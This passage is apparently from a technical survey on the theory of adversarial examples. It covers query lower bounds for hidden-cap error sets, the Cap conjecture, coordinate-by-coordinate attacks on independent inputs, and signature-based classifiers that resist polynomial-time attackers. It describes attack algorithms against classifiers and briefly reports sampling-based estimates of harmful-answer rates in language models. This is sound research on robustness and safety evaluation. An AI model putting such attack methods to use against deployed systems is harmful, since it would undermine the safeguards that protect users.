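The vector of signs is typically about 37° from u, so the attack reaches about 64% of the adversarial risk. It takes around 700 queries on average, a twentieth of what the averaging attack needs.

The search can also be somewhat faster, because the error region in Cap(δ) extends outwards from the sphere and a point further out is more likely to be above the required height. At a radius just below 1.15, about 2.2% of points are errors instead of 1%, which cuts the expected search from 200 queries to about 93. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that a learner in their problem could find the rare side almost at once by querying points extremely far from the origin. They add that even a tiny amount of label noise would prevent this from working.

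Every strategy has to search for a first error. Until the attacker finds one, every answer is the same, so its queries follow a fixed list of points. Each point on the list is an error with probability at most about 1.1%. An attacker that has found no error must output a map chosen in advance, which works for an exponentially small share of directions. At κ = 0.01, the attacker therefore needs around 90 queries to find an error, however little information it needs afterwards.

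Whether finding the first error or learning the direction takes more queries depends on how rare errors are. If the cap covered a millionth of its sphere, random inputs would reveal the first error after two million queries on average, and learning the direction would still take only about 500 more. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* calculates that, for a model that fails on one random input in a thousand, finding a failure takes 1,000 queries on average and 4,606 for a 99% chance of success. In the paper's worst case for evaluators that adapt their queries, a random function scatters the failures, so finding one gives no useful information about where the others are. The cap is easier because an evaluator can start from a single error to find the cap's edge, which reveals the direction.

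Evaluators of language models face a similar search, except that the randomness is often in the model's answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most likely next word, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request. To reduce sampling, they altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then corrected the estimates for this change. The method estimated probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It resembles querying further out from the sphere, but requires access to the model's internals, which a hard-label attacker doesn't have. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) instead uses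 first-round results and similarities between prompts to choose which prompts to resample, which can save queries only if failures have some structure in common.

### What remains unproved for quadratic networks

Głuch and Urbanke conjecture that a real quadratic network with a risk of 1% is at least as hard to attack as Cap(0.01). They reason that the network's error set contains more randomness than a single cap. However, not all randomness hinders an attacker, and real networks also differ from the cap in several ways.

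The network's boundary is an ellipsoid centred at the origin, so the network misclassifies −x whenever it misclassifies x. Its errors would therefore average to roughly zero, but an attacker could instead look for the direction in which they vary most. For two opposite caps that together cover 1% of the sphere, the variance along their axis is about eight times that in any other direction, and order d errors are again enough to find the axis. But the networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained had wrong coefficients along hundreds of axes, so their error regions are closer to many caps than to one or two.

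The trained networks also had error rates far below 1%. For the network with an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, searching random inputs would be hopeless. But an attacker can query points off the spheres, and the ellipsoid passes through the gap between them, where its boundary is easy to find.

Głuch and Urbanke expected that order d² queries would be enough to attack the whole network, because about d² numbers describe an ellipsoid. This is easy to confirm up to a logarithmic factor. Every ray from the origin crosses the boundary once, and binary search finds the crossing. Its distance from the origin gives one linear equation for the entries of the symmetric matrix that defines the ellipsoid. In 500 dimensions, this matrix has 125,250 independent entries. At 20 queries per ray, the attacker therefore recovers the entire decision boundary with about 2.5 million queries.

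No comparable lower bound is known for trained quadratic networks, and the accuracy-based bound of Theorem 4 appears to guarantee almost nothing when inputs can lie off the spheres.

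## Many hidden error regions reduced to one

The errors of a trained quadratic network are closer to many caps than to one, so Głuch and Urbanke also consider error sets made of k separate caps. They show how to turn an attacker for k caps into an attacker for one cap, so a lower bound for one cap carries over to k. The resulting one-cap attacker is too weak for Lemma 1 to cover, so the bounds for k caps rest on an unproved conjecture.

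### Two ways to scatter k caps

Both problems use the two concentric spheres and spread the errors over k caps, each covering a fraction δ/k of its sphere. A separate coin toss puts each cap on the inner or the outer sphere.

- In Capsₖ^i.i.d.(δ), the k caps point in independent random directions.
- In Capsₖ^𝒢(δ), a distribution 𝒢 fixes how the caps lie relative to each other, and one random rotation then turns the whole arrangement. For example, 𝒢 might make all the directions perpendicular.

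If 𝒢 draws independent directions, the two problems are the same, and for k = 1 both reduce to Cap(δ).

With δ = 0.01, the risk stays at about 0.005 for every k. Smaller caps start higher. In units of 1/√d, a cap covering 1% of the sphere starts at height 2.33, and one covering 0.1% starts at 3.09. The distance the attacker can move an input grows to match, so the attacker can always move one from height 0 into a cap on the inner sphere.

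Each inner cap can therefore be reached from half of the inner sphere, and with a few caps, nearly every point on that sphere can reach at least one. With five caps on each sphere, the adversarial risk is about 0.86, compared with 0.25 for a single inner cap. An attacker with α = 1/2 then has to move about 43% of all inputs into the caps.

### Planting fake caps

Lemma 2 deals with independent caps. Suppose an attacker 𝒜 succeeds against k of them with q queries, α = 1/2 and κ = 0.01. Someone who faces a single cap of size 0.01/k can use 𝒜 as follows:

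1. Draw k − 1 fake caps at random, with a coin toss for the sphere of each.
2. Run 𝒜. If it queries a point inside a fake cap, return the wrong label without asking the real classifier. Pass every other query on.
3. Output the map that 𝒜 produces.

Each query by 𝒜 costs at most one real query, so the new attacker also needs at most q. The real cap and the fake ones together follow exactly the distribution that 𝒜 expects. (The printed algorithm ends the fake outer caps at radius 1.4 and the real ones at 1.495. This must be a slip, because 𝒜 could then tell them apart.)

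With probability 0.99, the map pushes at least half of the adversarial risk into the k caps, so at least one cap receives at least 1/(2k) of the risk. 𝒜 cannot distinguish the real cap from the others, so by symmetry the real cap receives that much with probability at least 0.99/k. Głuch and Urbanke also require at least one of the k caps to lie on the inner sphere, which fails with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The success probability is therefore at least 0.99/k − 2⁻ᵏ, which is always more than 1/(3k).

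The new attacker therefore has α = 1/(2k) and κ = 1 − 1/(3k). For k = 10, α = 0.05 and κ ≈ 0.967. If the cap is on the inner sphere, the attacker has to move 1.25% of all inputs into the cap, and may fail on 29 out of 30 caps.

Part of the loss in κ is avoidable. The union of all k caps contains the real cap, so its adversarial risk is at least as large as the real cap's. A share 1/(2k) of the union's risk is therefore always enough, and the condition on the inner sphere is unnecessary. The success probability becomes 0.99/k, so κ falls from 0.967 to 0.901 for k = 10.

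The loss in α is harder to avoid because 𝒜 might divide its inputs evenly among the caps. With ten caps, each would receive about 4.3% of all inputs, or 17% of what a single inner cap could receive. For large k, this ratio is about 2/k.

### Copying the real cap

The attacker can't plant fake caps in a prescribed arrangement, such as nine caps perpendicular to the real one, without knowing where the real one is. Lemma 3 uses rotated copies of the real cap instead.

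The attacker picks k rotations and simulates a classifier that errs at a point x whenever the real classifier errs at any of the k rotated copies of x. For each copy, the attacker tosses a coin to decide whether to move it to the other sphere by multiplying or dividing its length by 1.3. Each simulated query now requires k real ones. The attacker translates 𝒜's map back through each of the k rotations and combines the resulting k maps for the real sphere.

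The new attacker leaves inputs on the outer sphere alone, because a move copied from the inner sphere would be 1.3 times too long there. It can therefore succeed only if the real cap is on the inner sphere, which has probability 1/2. After allowing for the failures of 𝒜 and for the case where no copy lands on the inner sphere, Głuch and Urbanke obtain a success probability of 0.24. For ten caps, the two lemmas compare as follows:

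| | Attacker for ten caps | One-cap attacker, Lemma 2 | One-cap attacker, Lemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | q | q | 10q |
| α | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| κ | 0.01 | 0.967 | 0.76 |
| Arrangement of the caps | | independent | any |

If an attacker at these settings needs order d queries for one cap, then k independent caps also need order d, but k caps in a prescribed arrangement need only order d/k. Głuch and Urbanke compare trained quadratic networks with the case k = d, where d/k is a constant, so the second bound is trivial.

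### Two gaps in the proof of Lemma 3

The combined map is the average of the k translated maps, or what Głuch and Urbanke call a linear combination of transport maps. It sends 1/k of the probability at each input to each of k destinations. But an ε-perturbation has to send each input to a single destination. Averaging the destinations would give a single point, but pushes in different directions partly cancel, so that point may miss the cap.

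The attacker can easily close this gap by using a digit of the input to choose the map. For k = 10, the twelfth decimal digit of the input's first coordinate can determine which of the ten maps to apply. That digit is almost unrelated to whether a map carries the input into the cap, so each map keeps about a tenth of its successes, as in the mixture. If a map happens to depend on the twelfth digit, the attacker can use a later one. The loss in α can be made arbitrarily small.

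A more serious problem is that the algorithm's rotations can put the copies of the cap in the wrong arrangement. The rotations carry a fixed reference direction e₁ to the directions drawn from 𝒢, and according to a comment, any such rotations are valid. They would correctly arrange copies of a cap around e₁, but the real cap points in an unknown direction u, and the copies of u can end up in a completely different arrangement.

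For two perpendicular caps in 500 dimensions, the first rotation can leave everything in place and the second can be a quarter turn in the plane of the first two coordinates. The quarter turn carries e₁ to a perpendicular direction. But a typical u has only 0.4% of its squared length in that plane, so the two copies of the real cap end up about 5° apart instead of 90°. 𝒜 wasn't designed for this arrangement, so its guarantee no longer applies.

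For two caps, the attacker can instead rotate each pair of coordinates (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on) by 90°. This turns every vector by exactly 90°, including the unknown u. Multiplying blocks of four coordinates by quaternions similarly gives four perpendicular copies. But by a theorem of Hurwitz and Radon, four is the most that can work for every u in 500 dimensions, and 18 is the most in 512 dimensions. With more caps, the copies could match the arrangement only approximately, and the proof would have to show that 𝒜 still succeeds. Lemma 3 is therefore unproved for general arrangements.

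The attacks in both lemmas also use coin tosses, although the definition requires a deterministic attacker. This is harmless because the attacker can fix the best outcome of the coins in advance, as with any randomized attack.

### The Cap conjecture

The two lemmas give lower bounds only if even a very weak one-cap attacker needs many queries. Głuch and Urbanke conjecture that, for every k from 1 to d, an attacker on Cap(0.01/k) with α at least 1/(2k) and κ at most 1 − 1/(3k) needs at least order d queries. They call this the *Cap conjecture* and present both bounds for k caps as conditional on it. In the version published at ICML, they also present their summary of the results on quadratic networks as conditional on it.

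The case k = 1 of the conjecture is stronger than Lemma 1, although they call the two equivalent. It covers every attacker with α of at least 1/2, whereas Lemma 1 covers only those with α close to 1. An attacker that reaches 60% of the adversarial risk with ten queries would refute the conjecture but not Lemma 1. The case k = 1 does hold in high dimensions, by the argument about perpendicular caps that extended Lemma 1 to α = 1/2. The same argument works for any fixed k. For k = 10, one map can reach α = 0.05 on at most about 1,000 mutually perpendicular inner caps, so the share of directions for which the map works becomes exponentially small as d grows.

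### An attack with fewer than order d queries

The conjecture is also meant to hold when k grows with d, but it appears to fail in that case. The following calculations are not in Głuch and Urbanke's paper.

An attacker that may fail on 29 caps out of 30 could try guessing a direction. For k = 10 and an inner cap, it needs 2.5% of the inner sphere to land in a cap that covers 0.1% of it. Moving every input in one direction v achieves this if the correlation between v and the cap's direction (the cosine of the angle between them) is at least 0.37. A bound on cap volumes in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) shows how rare such guesses are. In d dimensions, it implies that a random direction has correlation c or more with a given one with probability at most

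½(1 − c²)^((d−2)/2).

In 500 dimensions, this is less than one in 10¹⁵ for c = 0.37, so guessing doesn't threaten the conjecture.

A few queries change this. A random input falls in the cap with probability 0.005/k, and the attacker has to succeed with probability only 1/(3k). Both probabilities shrink in proportion to 1/k, so about 70 random queries are enough however large k is. Many more would be needed if the attacker had to succeed almost every time. For k = 10, the formula in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* gives ln(100)/0.0005 ≈ 9,210 random queries for a 99% chance of a hit.

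After a hit, the attacker can find the edge of the cap with about 15 queries and then test coordinates one at a time, as in the earlier attack on Cap(0.01). Testing m of the d coordinates gives a correlation of about √(2m/(πd)) with the cap's direction. The required correlation falls as k grows:

| k | Height of the cap, T | Correlation needed | Share of coordinates to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 0.71 | 79% |
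| 10 | 3.09 | 0.37 | 21% |
| 100 | 3.72 | 0.25 | 9.4% |
| 1,000 | 4.26 | 0.18 | 5.3% |
| 10,000 | 4.75 | 0.15 | 3.4% |

For every k, the attacker has to raise the share of the inner sphere in the cap by a factor of 25, from 0.01/k to 1/(4k). A push with correlation ρ lifts each input by ρT steps. Far out in the tail of a normal distribution, even a small lift of this size multiplies the share above a given height by a large factor, roughly e^(ρT²). Since 25 is about e^3.2, a correlation of about 3.2/T² is enough. T² grows like 2 ln(100k), so the number of coordinates to test is of order d/log²k.

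With k = d = 10,000, the whole attack takes fewer than 500 queries, including about 100 to find the cap with some margin. The logarithm grows slowly, but the ratio of queries to dimensions still falls towards zero. The conjecture is therefore false if it is meant to hold with the same constant for every k up to d.

### Counting without a reduction

The bounds for k caps hold without the conjecture, at least when k is fixed. Theorem 1's counting bound applies directly to k caps, and a short argument (again not in the paper) gives the required estimate.

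For a fixed map and a cap that starts at height T, an input can land in the cap only if it started above height (1 − c)T or its move lifted it by more than cT. Such a lift requires the move to have a correlation of more than c with the cap's direction. For any single input, the formula from the previous calculation limits the share of cap directions for which this happens. The same limit holds for the average over all inputs, so by Markov's inequality, only a tiny share of directions can have many inputs lifted that far.

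With ten caps in 500 dimensions, not all on the outer sphere, the adversarial risk is at least 0.25, so a successful map moves at least 12.5% of all inputs into the caps. At least one cap then receives at least 1.25% of all inputs, or 2.5% of its sphere. With c = 0.34, only about 2.07% of the sphere started high enough to reach the cap without a large lift, so the map must have given a large lift to at least 0.43%. A given map does this for at most about 6 × 10⁻¹² of all cap directions, so the chance that it does this for any of the ten caps is at most about 6 × 10⁻¹¹. The counting bound then gives 34 queries, and roughly one more for every eleven additional dimensions.

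The final random rotation makes each cap point in a uniformly random direction in every arrangement. The chances for ten caps can be added up even if the caps aren't independent. So for any fixed k, both problems need order d queries. This result doesn't rely on a conjecture and avoids the factor k lost in Lemma 3. For a single cap at α = 1/2, the same method gives a lower bound of more than 200 queries in 500 dimensions, whereas the argument with perpendicular caps gave a bound of less than one.

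Order d queries are also enough for a fixed number of caps. With five caps on each sphere, an attacker needs to push 43% of all inputs into caps. It can push about 49% into two inner caps and one outer cap once it has learned their directions accurately, which takes order d queries per direction.

When k grows with d, the counting argument gives a lower bound of order d/log²k. The constants are small, so the bound guarantees only about 100 queries for 10,000 caps in 10,000 dimensions, and it guarantees none for 500 caps in 500 dimensions. Lemma 2 can't prove a higher rate than d/log²k, because the attack on the one-cap problem already achieves that rate. Independent caps may still need order d queries when k is large, since one push would have to work for many unrelated directions at once. Proving this would require analyzing all k caps together.

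### Repeating an attack from random angles

κ is the easier to restore of the two parameters that the reductions weaken. Suppose an attack on one cap of size 0.001 succeeds with probability 1/30. The attacker can rotate the whole space at random, run the attack on the rotated classifier and rotate the resulting map back. The real cap stays fixed, but the rotated cap points in a new random direction each time, so each rotation gives another independent chance of success.

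Rotation can't change which sphere the cap is on. An attack that works only on inner caps will fail half the time, however often the attacker repeats it. But on at least one of the spheres, the success probability must be 1/30 or more. Suppose this is the inner sphere. After 40 runs, at least one has succeeded with probability

1 − (29/30)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.74,

provided that the cap is on that sphere. The overall success probability is at least half of this, or 37%.

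The attacker also needs to find out which of the 40 maps works. It can apply each map to 4,000 random inputs from the inner sphere, query the moved points and count the errors. This is enough to reliably distinguish a successful map, which sends at least 2.5% of the inputs into the cap, from one that sends at most half that share there. The attacker may choose a map between these two levels, so this test can reduce α by up to half.

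The whole procedure takes 40q + 160,000 queries and brings κ from 0.967 to below 2/3, the value in Lemma 1. For a general k, the number of runs grows in proportion to k, and the number of checks in each run grows slightly faster than k. None of these numbers depends on the dimension. So for fixed k, an attack that uses far fewer than order d queries at the conjecture's κ would give such an attack at κ = 2/3, with α at most halved.

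No comparable method is known for raising α in general. In the four-pocket example, repeating the zero-query attack that reaches α = 1/4 produces the same map again, and reaching α = 1/2 still takes two queries. The attacker also can't simply merge several maps that each reach a small α, because that would require knowing which map works for each input.

Caps have enough structure to avoid this problem. Once a check finds an error, the attacker can find the cap's edge and learn its direction, which raises α to 1/2 or more. But this takes order d more queries, as many as the lower bound is meant to prove necessary. So even a perfect bound for attackers at α = 1/2 would not rule out attacks at α = 1/(2k) that use far fewer queries.

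## Attackers limited by running time instead of queries

In the previous sections, attackers had a limited number of queries but could compute for as long as they liked. Cryptographers usually limit computing time instead. An attacker may know the whole system but must finish in *polynomial time*, meaning in a number of steps that is polynomial in the input length. Such an attacker has time to make the order d queries that a hidden cap requires. To stop it, a classifier's adversarial examples would have to take too long to compute, even though they exist.

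Whether limiting an attacker to polynomial time can protect a classifier depends on the inputs. If their coordinates are independent and the attacker may change a small share of them, a polynomial-time attack always exists. If every input carries a digital signature, finding an adversarial example can be as hard as forging a signature.

### Hard to learn or hard to attack

A limit on running time can also apply to the defender, and the two cases are easily confused. The attacker benefits if robust classifiers are computationally hard to learn, while the defender benefits if attacks are computationally hard to find.

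*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) constructs a task that a simple linear classifier solves. Polynomially many examples contain enough information to find a robust classifier for this task, but a learner that uses statistical queries, which return averages over the data instead of individual examples, needs exponentially many queries to find one.

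In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) constructed tasks with m-bit inputs where an efficient classifier withstands m/8 changed bits, but no polynomial-time learner can find a robust classifier that beats guessing. They assume that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist. Conversely, any task with an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn would yield a one-way function, and they would be surprised if natural tasks such as image recognition yielded one.

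*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, robust learning needs no more training examples than ordinary learning, up to constant factors. Efficient algorithms for robust learning are harder to find. For Gaussian inputs, *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) explains that a learner can efficiently match the accuracy of the best robust classifier in a class, but the classifier it learns may not be robust.

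Attacks can still be easy. In the tasks of Degwekar and colleagues, a single polynomial-time attacker defeats every classifier that an efficient learner could produce.

### Attacking one coordinate at a time

Earlier theorems, such as the one by Diochnos and colleagues for random bits, show that most inputs have an error nearby but not how to find it. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) gives an algorithm that finds such errors. It works whenever the n coordinates of an input are independent, even if they have different distributions, and it measures distance by the number of changed coordinates. If the error rate is a constant above zero, the attack raises it to nearly 1 by changing about √n coordinates.

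The attacker needs only the classifier's labels, the true labels and a source of random inputs. It decides on the coordinates in order and keeps track of one number, the *current chance*. This is the probability of an error if the coordinates decided so far stay fixed and the attacker draws all the others at random. It starts at the risk μ and ends at 1 if the finished input is an error, or at 0 if it is not. For a threshold τ, the rule for each coordinate is:

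1. If some value would raise the current chance by at least τ, use the value that raises it most.
2. Otherwise, if the input's own value would lower the chance by at least τ, replace it with the best value available.
3. Otherwise, keep the input's own value.

Suppose inputs are four random bits and the classifier is wrong on those with at least three ones, so the risk is 5/16. With τ = 0.2, the attack on the input 0101 goes as follows:

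| Bit | Chance before | Chance if 0 | Chance if 1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3125 | 0.125 | 0.5 | keep 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.25 | keep 1 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | change to 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | keep 1 |

The result, 0111, is an error one change away from the original.

The attack usually works because the coordinates it leaves alone under rule 3 rarely lower the current chance by much in total. Each moves it by less than τ, and on average they don't lower it. Their effects add up like n small coin tosses, so the total is rarely much more than τ√n. The attack fails only if these coordinates together lower the chance by at least its initial value μ, which happens with probability at most about e^(−μ²/(2nτ²)). A threshold τ somewhat below μ/√n therefore makes failure unlikely.

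A similar argument limits the number of changes. At every step, the expected rise in the current chance is at least τ times the probability of a change. The chance can rise by at most 1 − μ in total, so the expected number of changes is at most (1 − μ)/τ. For a target error rate ρ, the theorem of Mahloujifar and Mahmoody allows an average of

(2/μ) · √(n · ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

changes.

The factor 1/μ seriously weakens the bound when the risk μ is small. With 10,000 random bits, a risk of 0.1 and ρ = 0.99, the formula gives 4,604 changes. With a risk of 0.01, it gives about 46,000, which is more than the number of bits. The bound becomes useless once the risk falls to about 1/√n.

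### Measuring gains as ratios

The input 0011 in the four-bit example shows how the attack can fail when errors are rare. With τ = 0.2, the attacker keeps the first 0, which lowers the current chance to 0.125. The second 0 lowers it to zero, but the loss is only 0.125, which is below τ, so the attacker keeps that bit too. The attacker can then no longer succeed, even though changing either bit would have been enough.

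*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) fixed this by comparing ratios instead of differences. Its attacker intervenes if some value would multiply the current chance by at least e^λ, or if the input's own value would divide it by at least that much. A fall to zero always meets the second condition, so the attacker prevents it. With e^λ = 3, the attack on 0011 keeps the first 0, changes the second to 1 and ends at 0111.

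The number of changes follows from looking at the logarithm of the current chance, which has to rise by ln(1/μ) in total. Each change contributes at least λ, while random variation costs at most λ²/2 per coordinate on average. The expected number of changes K therefore satisfies

λK ≤ ln(1/μ) + nλ²/2.

The best choice of λ gives K ≤ √(2n · ln(1/μ)). The table compares the average number of changes for 10,000 random bits and a 99% success rate. The second column is for the error set that is hardest to reach and an attacker who knows the whole set and moves every input to the nearest error.

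| Risk | Fully informed attacker | Difference rule | Ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66 | 4,604 | 215 |
| 0.01 | 116 | no useful bound | 303 |
| 0.001 | 155 | no useful bound | 372 |
| 0.000001 | 238 | no useful bound | 526 |

If the attacker has a fixed limit on changes instead of a limit on their average number, a limit of order √(n · ln(1/(μ(1 − ρ)))) is enough. No attack can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even with unlimited computing power. The running time is polynomial in n, 1/μ and 1/(1 − ρ), so the attack is efficient for any risk that shrinks no faster than a power of 1/n.

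The attacker can't calculate the current chance exactly, so the attacker estimates it by completing the input at random many times and querying each result. Very small chances would take too many queries to estimate, so the attack gives up if the current chance falls far below μ. Etesami and colleagues prove that this rarely happens.

Polynomial time can still be impractical. For 10,000 bits and a 99% success rate, the precision used in the proof requires more than 10²² queries for a single estimate. The proof doesn't cover estimates accurate to only 1%, but even those would take about a million queries each at a risk of 0.01, and the attacker needs an estimate for every coordinate. The attack on a hidden cap took about 700 queries in total because it exploited the cap's simple shape, while this algorithm has to work for any error set.

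### Queries made after the input arrives

This attack receives an input first and then makes queries about it, unlike a q-bounded adversary, so the result doesn't give an upper bound on query complexity as Głuch and Urbanke define it.

An attacker who must fix a map in advance can need exponentially more queries than one who has already received an input. Suppose each string of 10,000 bits is an error independently with probability 0.01. An attacker who has received an input can query strings one bit away until it finds an error, which takes about 100 queries. An attacker who must fix a map in advance learns nothing about the strings it hasn't queried, and each error it finds is within a few hundred bit changes of only a tiny share of all strings. It therefore needs exponentially many queries to reach half of the adversarial risk.

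Etesami and colleagues also asked which queries are necessary once the input is known. In their example, each coordinate is +1 or −1 and is multiplied by the matching sign in a secret list. The input is an error if these products sum to zero or less. With 10,000 coordinates, an input whose products sum to 100 becomes an error if the attacker flips 50 coordinates whose products are +1. If the attacker picks 50 coordinates at random, the chance that all of their products are +1 is about one in 10¹⁵.

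An attacker who queries only points it could output can't do much better. As in the search for a hidden cap, its queries follow a fixed list until it finds an error. Etesami and colleagues prove that no polynomial-length list of nearby points is likely to contain an error. An efficient attack therefore has to query points farther from the input than its output is allowed to be. The random completions do this because they redraw every coordinate the attacker hasn't decided yet.

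The attack also depends on the coordinates being independent, because then the later coordinates of the real input are still distributed like fresh random draws after the attacker changes an early one. If the coordinates depend on each other, as neighbouring pixels in a photograph do, changing one pixel can make the rest of the picture atypical. The estimates would then apply to random completions that differ systematically from the actual input. For this reason, Etesami and colleagues say that their attacks don't rule out robust classifiers for images or speech.

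### Carrying the attack to Gaussian inputs

To attack inputs in another space, one can translate them into bit strings, run the attack there and translate the result back. This needs a map f from the new space to the old one and a map g in the opposite direction, both of which may use random choices. Etesami and colleagues require three things:

- **Probabilities:** f turns random inputs of the new space into nearly random inputs of the old one, and g does the reverse. Let η be the largest difference this makes to the probability of any event.
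- **Distances:** if two points of the old space are at distance t, g sends them to points at distance at most wt + b.
- **Return trips:** translating an input with f and back with g moves it by at most b.

If the original attack moves inputs by at most k, the new one moves them by at most wk + 2b. One b comes from the return trip and the other from the inexact distances. If the original attack succeeds with probability c(μ) against an error set of probability μ, the new one succeeds with probability at least c(μ/2 − η) − η, apart from a negligible term.

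The halving comes from the randomness in g, because the same bit string may translate to an error one time and to a correctly classified point the next. The printed proof targets strings that translate to errors at least half the time, but there are no such strings if, for example, each string translates to an error only 30% of the time. The proof can be fixed by targeting strings that translate to errors with probability at least μ/2. The attacker then has to repeat the last translation more often, but the theorem's bound still holds.

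The translation uses n bits for each of the n Gaussian coordinates, or n² in total. The number of ones among n random bits is approximately normal with a standard deviation of √n/2, so flipping one bit moves the Gaussian coordinate by order 1/√n. The attack flips order n of the n² bits, ignoring the logarithmic factor, so the ℓ1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates) is of order √n. Rounding adds at most order 1/√n per coordinate, or √n overall, so it doesn't affect the growth rate.

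Etesami and colleagues treat η as negligible in this case. A rough calculation suggests that simple rounding makes η about 1/√n, because a count of bits is not exactly normally distributed. The guarantee would then not hold for risks of that size or smaller. Choosing the rounding intervals to match the probabilities of the bit counts exactly should fix this.

Attacks are harder when distance is measured in a straight line. For Gaussian inputs, the translated attack moves each input by about n^(1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, although a constant distance is enough when the risk is constant. On a unit sphere in d dimensions, the corresponding distances are about d^(−1/4) and d^(−1/2), or 0.1 and 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions, ignoring constants. Polynomial-time attacks work at the shorter distance when the error set is a hidden cap, but the gap remains for error sets without such a simple shape.

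### Making an attack as hard as a forgery

In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) used digital signatures to construct a classifier that polynomial-time attackers can't defeat but attackers with unlimited running time can. The owner of a secret key can sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. Without the secret key, a polynomial-time algorithm has a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a new message.

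The attacker in this model receives a random input with its true label. It may query the classifier and draw more examples, and then outputs a version of the input with at most a given number of bits changed. It wins if the classifier gives this version a label other than the original's true label. The classifier may also reject an input as tampered with, and an attacker who changed the input then loses.

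The construction can start from any task and any classifier h, including one with low risk and high adversarial risk:

1. For each input x, generate a new pair of keys and sign x with the secret one.
2. Encode the public key with an error-correcting code. The encoded key has n bits, and anyone can recover the original key from it after up to tn changes, where t is a constant such as 0.1.
3. Attach the signature and the encoded public key to x, and leave the label unchanged.
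4. To classify an input, recover the public key and check the signature. If it is valid, return h(x). Otherwise reject the input.

Each input has its own pair of keys. A single pair for all inputs would be simpler, but the learner would have to obtain the public key separately from the data, and only the owner of the secret key could generate new examples. With new keys for each input, an attacker could try to substitute its own pair. The error-correcting code prevents this, because an attacker who changes at most tn bits can't change the key that the classifier recovers.

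The security proof is a reduction that turns any successful attacker into a forger. The forger receives a public key and one valid signature on a random x. It encodes the key, combines x, the signature and the encoded key into an input, and runs the attacker on it. The attacker's output still contains the same public key. If the classifier accepts this output and x has changed, the new signature is a forgery. If x hasn't changed, the classifier returns h(x), which is wrong only as often as h is on ordinary inputs. A polynomial-time attacker's success probability is therefore at most the risk of h plus a negligible amount. Publishing the classifier's code would not help the attacker if h runs in polynomial time.

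An attacker with unlimited time can find a nearby x′ that h misclassifies and then try every possible signature until one is valid. If changing b bits is enough to make h fail and a signature has ℓ bits, the attack changes at most b + ℓ bits in total.

Suppose x has 10,000 bits, the signature has 500, the encoded key has 200,000 and t = 0.1. A polynomial-time attacker may change 20,000 bits, enough to replace all of x, and still almost never gains anything. An unlimited attacker who can fool h with 50 changes needs at most 550. The theorem concerns growth rates. For a fixed original task, the number of changes the classifier withstands grows in proportion to n, while ℓ grows only like a power of log n. Signatures this short require assuming one-way functions that take exponential time to invert, a stronger assumption than signatures normally need.

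In Głuch and Urbanke's terms, this classifier has a query complexity of zero, because an attacker with unlimited computing power already knows it. Limits on queries and limits on time therefore protect against different attackers.

The result doesn't contradict the attacks on independent coordinates, because the bits of a signature depend on both the message and the key. A random completion of a partly fixed input would almost always have an invalid signature, so the classifier would reject it.

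### Without the option to reject

The signature classifier rejects harmless changes along with malicious ones. If transmission noise flips a single bit of x, the signature becomes invalid and the classifier gives no label. This model counts rejection as a success for the defender. Garg and colleagues acknowledge, however, that some systems, such as those reading traffic signs in real time, must always give an answer.

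They therefore built a second task, in which the label depends on the signature itself. Each input contains a message and a public key, both protected by error-correcting codes, and n copies of a string. The string is a valid signature on the message if the label is 1 and a random invalid one if the label is 0. The classifier outputs 1 if at least one copy is valid.

An attacker has to spoil all n copies to turn a 1 into a 0, which takes more changes than it is allowed, and has to forge a signature to turn a 0 into a 1. A polynomial-time attacker can do neither, so it almost never wins. An attacker with unlimited time can find a valid signature and write it over one copy, which takes at most ℓ changes. This works on every input with label 0, so the adversarial risk is 1/2.

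Unlike the previous construction, this one can't protect an existing classifier. It also depends on judging the attack by the original input's true label. The altered input has one valid signature among n copies, which almost never occurs naturally. If the true label of such an input is 1, the classifier labels it correctly, and the attack fails under the error-set definition.

### Hard problems are necessary

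Garg and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Suppose a polynomial-time learner produces classifiers that unlimited attackers defeat noticeably more often than polynomial-time attackers do, on inputs that an efficient algorithm can generate. Training a classifier and drawing a random input then gives a logical formula whose solutions are the allowed changes to the input that make the classifier wrong. The formula has a solution whenever an unlimited attacker would win, but polynomial-time algorithms find a solution noticeably less often. By combining many such formulas, they obtain problems in the class NP that almost always have solutions, but efficient algorithms almost never find them.

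Proving unconditionally that a classifier has this kind of protection would therefore prove that P ≠ NP. Garg and colleagues leave open whether such a classifier would yield one-way functions. Degwekar and colleagues proved that tasks whose robust classifiers are hard to learn do yield them.

### Is the task artificial?

The protection comes from signatures added to the data, which photographs don't have. Garg and colleagues acknowledge this and call their result a proof of existence, saying that nobody had previously proved that computational hardness could help robustness. They also point out that the number of ways to alter a high-dimensional input is exponentially large, so natural tasks could have a similar gap between efficient and unlimited search. If so, methods that certify robustness may be too pessimistic when they assume that an attacker finds every adversarial example that exists.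 Certifying robustness against polynomial-time attackers might then give stronger guarantees for existing classifiers.

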